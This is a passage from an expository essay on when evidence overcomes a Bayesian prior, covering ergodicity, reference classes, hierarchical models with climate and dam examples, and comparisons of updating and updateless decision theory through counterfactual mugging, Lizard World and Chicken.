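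A disaster that Petra and Quinn survived would bring their estimates together. If the disaster would kill them both, neither will ever see one on record, and their estimates will differ tenfold for as long as they live unless they find some other kind of evidence.

### What one history cannot show

In time series analysis, a process is ergodic if averages along one long history match the averages over all the histories it could have produced. Tosses of a single coin are ergodic, but the process is not ergodic if someone first picks the coin at random from a mixed bag and then tosses it forever. The tosses show which kind of coin was picked, but not what share of the bag's coins are of that kind.

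Suppose that when a country adopts a constitution, chance determines whether its economy will grow fast or slowly, with probability w of fast growth. Ruth has a uniform prior for w, while Sam has a Beta(1,9) prior with a mean of 0.1. After a century of slow growth, both are certain which kind of constitution they live under, and they make the same forecasts for the economy. But the whole century counts as only one draw for estimating w. Ruth's estimate falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and Sam's from 1/10 to 1/11, and another thousand years of growth figures under the same constitution would not change either estimate.

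This matters only when somebody proposes to replace the constitution, which would mean a new draw. If reform is worthwhile only when w is above 1/5, Ruth votes for it and Sam votes against it. Like Gita and Hugo, they agree about the present arrangement but not about a new one.

Learning about extremes can be even harder in real processes, because the rules may change over time and make old observations less relevant. Weitzman thinks a non-ergodic, evolving process describes climate change better than the stationary one in the dismal theorem, and that extremes are much harder to learn about in such a process. The published model uses the stationary version because it is simpler.

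Ruth and Sam could use evidence from other countries. If 10 of 40 drew fast growth, Ruth's estimate becomes 0.26 and Sam's 0.22, and both vote for reform. But this works only if they accept that all 41 constitutions were draws with the same w.

### Which cases count as similar

A patient may face a particular operation only once, but thousands of others have had it, and their results bear on the decision. Making a choice only once therefore doesn't by itself prevent evidence from overcoming a prior. But the evidence has to come from other cases, and somebody has to judge which cases are relevant. Statisticians call the chosen group a reference class.

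Weitzman compares the risk of a large asteroid impact with that of catastrophic climate change. Astronomers know a good deal about the orbits of asteroids and the frequency of past collisions, so there is little room for disagreement about the risk of a large impact. Releasing so much greenhouse gas so quickly, by contrast, seems to have no precedent in the Earth's history. From the studies available in 2009, Weitzman very roughly guessed a 1% probability that warming would eventually exceed 20°C, and stressed that nobody could know the figure precisely.

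Nordhaus answered with a different kind of reference class, the large falls in countries' consumption recorded in two databases. In both, the tail is too thin for the dismal theorem to apply. These falls are evidence about how badly economies can do. They are evidence about an unprecedented climate only if its effects would resemble those of past economic disasters, and the databases can't show whether they would.

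Hierarchical models offer a more systematic way to choose a prior. They treat the unknown quantity in each case as a draw from a common population. An agent can use data from many cases to estimate the population's average and spread, and then base its prior for the next case on those estimates instead of inventing one.

Suppose two engineers, Tess and Umar, must decide whether a city should build a dam of a new design. Of 10,000 older dams, 1% have failed. If the new design behaves like the old ones, its chance of failure is also 1%. If it doesn't, both engineers would put the chance at 20%. Let q now be the probability that it behaves like the old ones. The overall chance of failure is

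0.01q + 0.2(1 − q)

Tess sets q at 0.9 and gets a risk of 2.9%, while Umar sets it at 0.5 and gets 10.5%. If the city will accept a risk of up to 5%, Tess recommends the dam and Umar opposes it. Records of another million old dams would make the 1% figure more precise but would not change q.

The hierarchical reply is to look at how earlier new designs turned out. Suppose there were 50, and 40 of them behaved like their predecessors. If Tess has a Beta(9,1) prior for the share that do, and Umar has a Beta(5,5) prior, q becomes 0.82 for her and 0.75 for him, and their risk estimates become 4.5% and 5.8%. The method has narrowed the gap between them from 7.6 percentage points to 1.3, but their estimates are still on opposite sides of the city's limit. More designs with a similar record would bring them to agree.

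But Umar may object that the new dam uses an untried material, and that only five of the 50 designs used one. If one of those five behaved like its predecessors, his q becomes 0.4 and his estimate of the risk becomes 12.4%. He and Tess have the same records but have chosen different reference classes. They could also model that choice, by asking how often an untried material had mattered in the past, but each step leaves fewer cases to learn from and requires a new judgment about which ones belong.

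Sometimes a theory can provide evidence that a count of similar cases can't. Nordhaus uses records of ancient climates to put an upper limit, though a fairly high one, on how much the planet warms in response to greenhouse gases. This doesn't require an earlier case of equally fast emissions, only that the same physics applied then. Weitzman replies that a limit on temperature would not limit the harm. Economists estimate the damage from extreme warming by extrapolating from guesses about mild warming, and formulas that agree at 2 or 3°C can differ enormously at 10°C.

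## How far updating and updateless agents really differ

Emil, Hugo, Lena and Quinn all update on everything they observe, but their priors still determine what they do. Abram Demski and Martín Soto, who have worked together on updateless theories, both think an updateless agent's fixed prior can bind it to its starting beliefs in a way that updating would not.

### One coin toss and a weekly bill

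*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) extends the counterfactual mugging (UDT stands for updateless decision theory). A coin has landed tails, and the stranger asks the agent for $100 every week, forever, because of that one toss. If the coin had landed heads, the stranger would have given the agent $10,000 in every week in which the agent would have paid on tails.

Let q be the agent's prior probability of heads. Under the prior, a policy of paying in any particular week is worth

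q × $10,000 − (1 − q) × $100

This is positive whenever q exceeds 1/101. It is the same in week 500 as in week 1, so an updateless agent with q above 1/101 pays forever. Discounting future money shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so it doesn't change whether the agent pays. If q is one half, the agent's expected gain from paying each week is $4,950 under its prior. If the coin landed tails, it has paid $52,000 after ten years.

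An updating agent refuses from the first week because, once it has seen tails, its posterior probability of heads is zero, whatever its prior q was. Two updating agents who start with q at 1/2 and 1/1,000 therefore behave identically from the first request. If the agents are updateless, the one with q at 1/2 always pays and the one with q at 1/1,000 always refuses.

Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth payment, and more so if the stranger uses a digit of π instead of a coin. Commenters replied that the repetition adds nothing, since a stranger who came once and asked for a recurring payment would pose the same choice. They are right about the arithmetic, so someone who thinks it right to pay once has no new reason to stop, though the example does show how long the prior's influence can last.

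### Lizard World

Demski gives another example, which doesn't depend on sympathy for the tired payer. Suppose the agent's prior is split equally between living on Earth and living in Lizard World, where the lizards reward the agent if its policy is to refuse the stranger on Earth. An updateless agent on Earth can see that it isn't in Lizard World, but it still weights the lizards' reward by the prior probability of one half. If the stranger's terms are as before and q is one half, the agent refuses whenever the lizards offer more than $4,950 a week. If its prior for Lizard World were one in a million, they would have to offer about $5 billion a week.

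The lizards could just as well reward any other behavior on Earth. An agent needs a broad prior to learn which world it is in, but a broad prior, such as Solomonoff's, contains many strange worlds. Demski concludes that an updateless agent with such a prior will probably not learn, because it will obey creatures it knows it will never meet. People who say that updateless theories solve a decision problem usually assume a prior that contains little besides that problem.

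One commenter objected that for every world that rewards an act, another might punish it. Demski granted that the post had overstated the danger, but doubted that all the rewards and punishments would cancel out. Another commenter pointed out that updating agents have a similar problem. An updating agent might believe, for example, that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples. Demski replied that an updating agent can lower the probability of such a hypothesis as evidence comes in, and that its designers can correct its expectations with feedback.

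This reply is only partly convincing. Evidence can't move an agent with a dogmatic prior while it obeys, and a god who stays silent until the agent dies gives it no evidence either. But an updating agent drops every hypothesis that its observations contradict, including the one that it lives among lizards.

### Beliefs frozen too early

Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* warns that updateless agents may act on wrong beliefs they held when they fixed their prior. Its main example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose a driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other goes straight, and −10 for a crash.

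Suppose an agent playing Chicken is 90% sure that its opponent will predict its policy and respond in whatever way is best for the opponent, and 10% sure that the opponent will go straight no matter what. Always going straight is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10, or −0.1. Swerving whenever the opponent goes straight is worth −1, because a predictor would exploit this policy by going straight. Always going straight is therefore better under this prior. If the agent then sees that its opponent has locked the steering wheel, an updating agent swerves and loses 1, while an updateless agent drives on and loses 10. If two updateless agents both start with this prior, they crash into each other.

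Soto agrees with Yudkowsky that updateless agents can respond to new information, but replies that they must choose in advance which information to respond to, perhaps after very little thought. Reading everything first and then deciding what to use doesn't help, because that decision would depend on everything the agent had read. The conflict disappears only if the agent can foresee how each piece of information will be useful. It could then plan, for example, to use a digit of π in a quiz show but ignore it when the stranger calls.

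A commenter suggested that a better policy for Chicken is to offer a fair arrangement and go straight just often enough to make bullying unprofitable. If the fair arrangement is a coin toss to decide who swerves, it is worth 0 to each driver. A driver who always goes straight then averages less than 0 if the other goes straight more than one time in eleven. Soto answers that the opponent may have a different idea of fairness and may punish this one. Whether the threat is worthwhile depends, again, on the prior.

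### When the two agents act alike

In each of these examples, the agent's payoff in one possible world depends on what it would do in a situation that arises only in another. Suppose instead that the payoff in each world depends only on the acts the agent takes at histories that occur in that world, and that the same is true of what it observes next. Let h be a history that policy π has a positive probability of reaching. The value of π under the prior is

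E[U | π] = P(h) × E[U | π, h] + P(not h) × E[U | π, not h]

If the policy changes only at h and at the histories that continue it, the last term stays the same, because those parts of the policy are never used in worlds where h doesn't occur. P(h) also stays the same, because everything that leads to h happens before the changed parts are used. The change therefore raises the policy's value under the prior exactly when it raises the expected value given h, which is what an updating agent compares.

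So the best policy under the prior is also best, given the evidence, at every history it might reach. Conversely, an updating agent that plans backwards from its last decision finds a policy with the highest value under the prior. If the updating and updateless agents break ties in the same way, they act alike at every history of positive probability. Their plans may differ at histories of probability zero.

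Suppose an urn of red and blue balls is equally likely to be 90% red or 90% blue. An agent draws a red ball, puts it back, and may bet that the next ball will also be red, gaining 1 if it is and losing 2 if it isn't. The updating agent now gives the next ball a 0.82 probability of being red, so it values the bet at 0.82 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.46. The updateless agent uses its prior to evaluate the policy of betting on red after drawing red. The prior probability of drawing red twice is 0.41, and that of drawing red then blue is 0.09, so the policy is worth 0.41 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.23. This is 0.46 multiplied by 0.5, the prior probability of drawing red first. Both values are positive, so both agents bet, even though the updateless agent still gives the two kinds of urn equal weight.

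Several authors have stated parts of this result. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* gives the condition without a proof. Pettigrew (2012) sets out a practical argument for conditioning that Peter Brown published in 1976. Brown's argument defines an act's utility only in worlds where the agent's evidence at the time of acting is true, so dependence between branches can't arise. *Why and why not Bayesian updating* discusses an axiom that Paolo Ghirardato calls consequentialism. After learning something, an agent that satisfies this axiom cares only about what its policies do in worlds where that thing is true. Counterfactual mugging violates the axiom.

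Theorists of learning agents often don't distinguish the two methods. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* defines its Bayesian agent as one that follows the policy with the highest value under the prior, which is the updateless formula. Leike and Hutter define AIXI as optimal at every history, including those of probability zero. In the environments they study, which respond only to what the agent actually does, the definitions agree at every history the agent might reach.

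If the two agents act alike, the prior influences both equally, and its influence washes out at the same speed. This follows from these results, though no author appears to have stated it in full. A prior can also tie an updating agent to an arbitrary plan. Leike proves that if only a fixed number of rounds matter, then for any deterministic policy there is a prior under which that policy's acts are the only optimal ones for as long as the agent follows it.

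The argument assumes that the agent remembers its whole history. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) describes a game in which a player forgets which of two earlier situations it was in. If this player takes the best act at each point, its expected payoff can be 2, while the best overall plan earns almost 2.5.

### The failures of washout, case by case

The examples from earlier sections all satisfy the condition, because nobody's payoff depends on what they would have done after seeing different evidence. Each person in the table would therefore act the same way with or without updating.

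| Failure | What both kinds of agent do | What would change their conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Emil pays 30 cents for a ticket worth 0.6 cents | Repeated values, which his measurements never show |
| Slow learning | Fay acts as if a fair coin had a chance near 0.4 or 0.6 after a million tosses | Many millions more tosses |
| Non-identification | Gita treats the population and Hugo doesn't | A perfect test on a few thousand people |
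| Disputed signals | Ida relies on the studies and Jon dismisses them | Studies of subsidies whose effects are known |
| Halted exploration | Lena never tries the other option | One trial |
| Rare events | Quinn stops buying protection after 400 quiet years | One disaster |

Inconsistency is the most surprising case because it shows that a fixed prior may not protect an agent from misleading data. *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009) takes measurements from an equal mixture of two bell curves, centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose an agent is certain that all the measurements come from only one of these curves and gives each curve probability one half. Its forecast for the first measurement is exactly right. Each measurement x multiplies the odds for the upper curve by e²ˣ. After 100 measurements, the odds are usually more than a million to one in one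 direction or the other, and they keep reversing as data accumulate.

When the agent favours the upper curve, it assigns an 84% probability to the next measurement being positive, although the true probability is 50%. It will pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the measurement is positive. An updateless agent with the same prior buys the ticket too. Its prior probability that any particular measurement is positive stays at 50%, but it is choosing a policy, and under its prior, tickets bought after such a record win 84% of the time. Keeping the prior fixed doesn't help, because under that prior the record is good evidence about the next measurement.

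When learning is slow, updating and updateless agents also change their behavior at the same time. When the ticket cost 58 cents, Ben began to buy at about the 1,900th toss, and he would begin at the same toss if he were updateless. For non-identified quantities, an updateless Hugo would plan for every possible set of test results, and his plan for a positive rate of 30% would be to leave people untreated. Updateless versions of Ida and Jon would reach the same lasting disagreement about the subsidy. They would act differently from their updating versions only if the disagreement led to bargaining in which each side predicted the other, as in Chicken.

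When exploration halts, updating and updateless agents can differ in one small way. Lena's best policy is never to try the other option, whether or not she updates. But if she were updateless and accepted any policy very close to the best, she could plan to try it after 50 rounds and would carry out that plan, whereas if she updated, she would abandon it when the time came.

### Evidence that never comes and evidence that changes nothing

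In the table's examples, the posterior still depends on the prior because the evidence is missing, uninformative or, in Emil's case, misread as a result of the prior itself. Updating therefore gives the agent no better basis for action. Both kinds of agent would act differently if they received the evidence in the last column.

In the weekly mugging, by contrast, the agent has seen the coin, which settles how it landed for any prior. Showing an updateless agent the coin a thousand more times would make no difference, because it pays for the sake of the effect its conduct has in the case where the coin lands heads.

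Even then, the updateless agent uses some of what it has learned. Suppose Ada and Ben are updateless and have seen 600 heads in 1,000 tosses of their coin. A stranger then uses the next toss for a single mugging, which costs $100 on tails and pays $75 on heads. Only worlds with the same first 1,000 tosses affect this choice. Across those worlds, the ratio of each agent's prior probabilities for heads and tails on the next toss equals the odds the agent would get by updating on the record. Paying is worthwhile if the resulting probability of heads exceeds 100/175, or 0.571. Ada's is 0.600, so she pays on tails, while Ben's is 0.564, so he refuses. After 100,000 tosses with the same share of heads, both pay.

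So evidence overcomes the prior for the coin's bias as quickly for updateless agents as for agents that update. Updateless agents act as if they had updated on everything except what differs between the linked worlds. In an ordinary mugging, the only difference is the result of one coin toss. In Lizard World, the linked worlds differ from the start, so nothing the agent learns on Earth affects how much weight it gives the lizards.

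An example from the comments on Demski's post shows how much depends on these links. An agent gives probability one half each to puppies and rainbows being the right thing to make, and will find out which is right before it acts. Making puppies is worth 90 if puppies are right, and making rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are right. Making the wrong thing is worth nothing. In a second version, whichever of the two is right, the agent also values having it made in the other branch.

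| Policy | Value if only the agent's own branch counts | Value if both branches count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever turns out to be right | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the first version, the updateless agent follows the evidence, as an updating agent would. In the second, it makes rainbows even after learning that puppies are right, because rainbows are slightly more valuable on average under its prior.

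An updating agent may also be less certain than it seems about how the coin landed. To predict the agent's choice, the stranger might simulate asking it for money. An agent that hears the request then can't tell whether it is the real agent after tails or a simulation after heads. If it assigns probability q to being a simulation and cares about the real agent's money, it pays whenever q exceeds 1/101. It has updated correctly and still makes the same choice as an updateless agent. Hearing later requests doesn't help it work out whether it is real or simulated.

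*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) studies this approach for agents that value acts by their causal effects. It shows that, in one class of problems, every policy that is best in advance can also be justified from the agent's own point of view, given a suitable theory of where the agent might be. Soto regards such reductions as useful but incomplete. An opponent may have only a rough model of the agent, and the agent must still rely on its prior to judge how its choice affects that model.

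### Letting the facts in eventually

Demski proposes two conditions for an agent that is partly updateless but still learns. Let Pₙ be the original prior conditioned on the first n observations. Under *eventual learning*, the agent at time t follows the policy that is best under P_f(t), where f(t) may lag behind t but must grow without limit. Under *learning-UDT*, for each n there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best under Pₙ.

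As an example of eventual learning, suppose f(t) is t/10 and the agent sees the coin land tails in week 20. It pays from week 20 to week 199, a total of $18,000, and refuses from week 200, when its working beliefs first include the toss. If the stranger used a new coin every week, the latest toss would never be among those beliefs, so the agent would pay after every tails, provided it had already learned how the stranger behaves. In Lizard World, it would stop obeying the lizards once its working beliefs included the observation that it was on Earth.

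Eventual learning does not specify how long the lag must be, so an ordinary updating agent, with f(t) equal to t, also satisfies it. A longer lag preserves more of the benefit of being updateless but lets mistakes in the prior last longer.

Learning-UDT is harder to satisfy because it requires the original prior and all the later beliefs to agree in the long run. The weekly mugging makes this impossible when q is one half, because paying every week is best under P₀, while refusing every week is best under the beliefs that include the toss. But if payoffs never depend on other branches, any prior satisfies learning-UDT from the start, since the policy that is best under P₀ is also best under each later Pₙ. Demski leaves open whether a prior can satisfy learning-UDT and still be rich enough to learn about problems that include counterfactual muggings.

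In Demski's post, an imagined Bayesian critic objects that an agent with eventual learning would want to change its own design. At the outset, with q at one half, the agent values each payment after week 200 at $4,950, so it would bind its future self to keep paying. Demski replies that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would keep its own design either. A commenter suggests that it might not, because an agent's decision to build a successor and the successor's later decision may be correlated with different things. The agent may therefore not want its successor to reason in the same way.

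Horowitz (2025) argues in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring* that conditioning looks bad if one assesses it as people naturally assess plans, but that being disposed to condition is good. This dispute tends to treat the two assessments as one question. On her view, showing that an agent would not have chosen updating as its plan doesn't settle whether it should be an agent that updates.

Demski also considers treating the branches as parties to a bargain. Suppose the stranger will call five times and the agent starts with $500. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and on tails, rather than the sum of its expected gains. Never paying gives a product of 250,000, paying twice gives 6.15 million, paying three times gives 6.1 million, and paying every time gives zero because the tails side ends with nothing. The agent therefore pays twice. Demski admits that this is only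 a sketch. The tails side gains nothing, so it would have no reason to agree unless the arrangement were part of some larger bargain.

Soto doubts that such compromises resolve the underlying conflict. An agent that accepts some offers and refuses others gets some of each benefit, but on any particular offer it must still choose between acting on what it knows and doing what would benefit it in the other branch. Demski doesn't dispute this, but thinks a reasonable division across many offers is worth having.

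### Limits on dependence between branches

Instead of changing how the agent decides, one can restrict the worlds in its prior. Suppose that a payment in week t earned the agent only $10,000/2ᵗ on the heads side. The total influence of the tails side on the heads side would then be finite, however long the visits continued. The updateless agent would pay in week t only if

q/(1 − q) × 10,000/2ᵗ > 100

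With q at one half, the agent pays for six weeks and then refuses forever. With q at 0.99, it pays for thirteen weeks. Multiplying the prior odds by 99 therefore adds only seven weeks, just as worse starting odds added only a few tosses in Savage's argument. The prior washes out because the reasons to ignore the evidence weaken while the loss from ignoring it does not shrink.

Demski compares this restriction to assuming that an environment has no traps, which serves the same purpose as Leike's condition that environments be recoverable. The imagined critic asks why reality should limit dependence between branches, and says that without an answer, Demski is advising agents to be deluded. Demski concedes that reality doesn't rule out the weekly mugging or Lizard World, but suspects that an agent with limited computing power can believe in only finitely many such links between branches at a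 time.

A comment on the post accepts the comparison but concludes, less hopefully, that nobody can be perfectly faithful to a prior and also learn. The commenter would keep the prior fixed for physical facts and learn about logical ones. Such an agent would keep paying for the coin but stop paying for the digit of π once it had worked out the digit. When a commenter on Soto's post proposed a similar division, Soto replied that no sharp line separates the two kinds of fact, and that other agents might gain an advantage by not updating on logic.

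*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* suggests using different beliefs for different effects of the same act. For an act's effects on its own future, the agent uses its current beliefs. For effects on another branch, it uses the beliefs of its latest past self that didn't yet know which branch it would be in. If effects on other branches are rare and limited in total, the agent's current beliefs will usually decide what it does. In Lizard World, though, the latest self that didn't know where it was had learned very little, so its beliefs were still close to the prior.

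The same post describes an update rule from infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent considers a set of possible environments and judges each policy by how it does in the worst of them. After reaching history h, the agent keeps three things for each environment: the probability of reaching h, what happens from h onwards, and the expected utility from cases in which h doesn't occur. With only one environment, the first and third are constants that don't affect the choice, so the agent acts like an ordinary updating agent. With several, they help determine which environment is worst, which keeps the agent's later choices in line with its original plan. Lim's decision maker departed from its plan because it chose the worst case again after each result of the study.

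*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements a version of this theory in a working agent. At every step, the agent calculates the worst-case value of each policy on a list, picks the policy with the highest one, draws an action from it and updates on what it observes. The agent's model lets the environment depend on the policy, so the model can represent problems in which somebody predicts what the agent will do. The agent therefore compares whole policies, as an updateless agent does, but still updates.

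Meulemans and colleagues instead describe an agent that updates and chooses single acts. It is unsure which policy it is running, so it treats its own act as evidence about which universe it inhabits. They argue that this captures some of the insights of functional decision theory, a relative of updateless decision theory, without having to say what would follow if a mathematical fact were different. Treating its acts as evidence can help the agent cooperate with its copies. But the agent still conditions on its history, so once it was certain that the coin had landed tails, it would refuse to pay from the first week.
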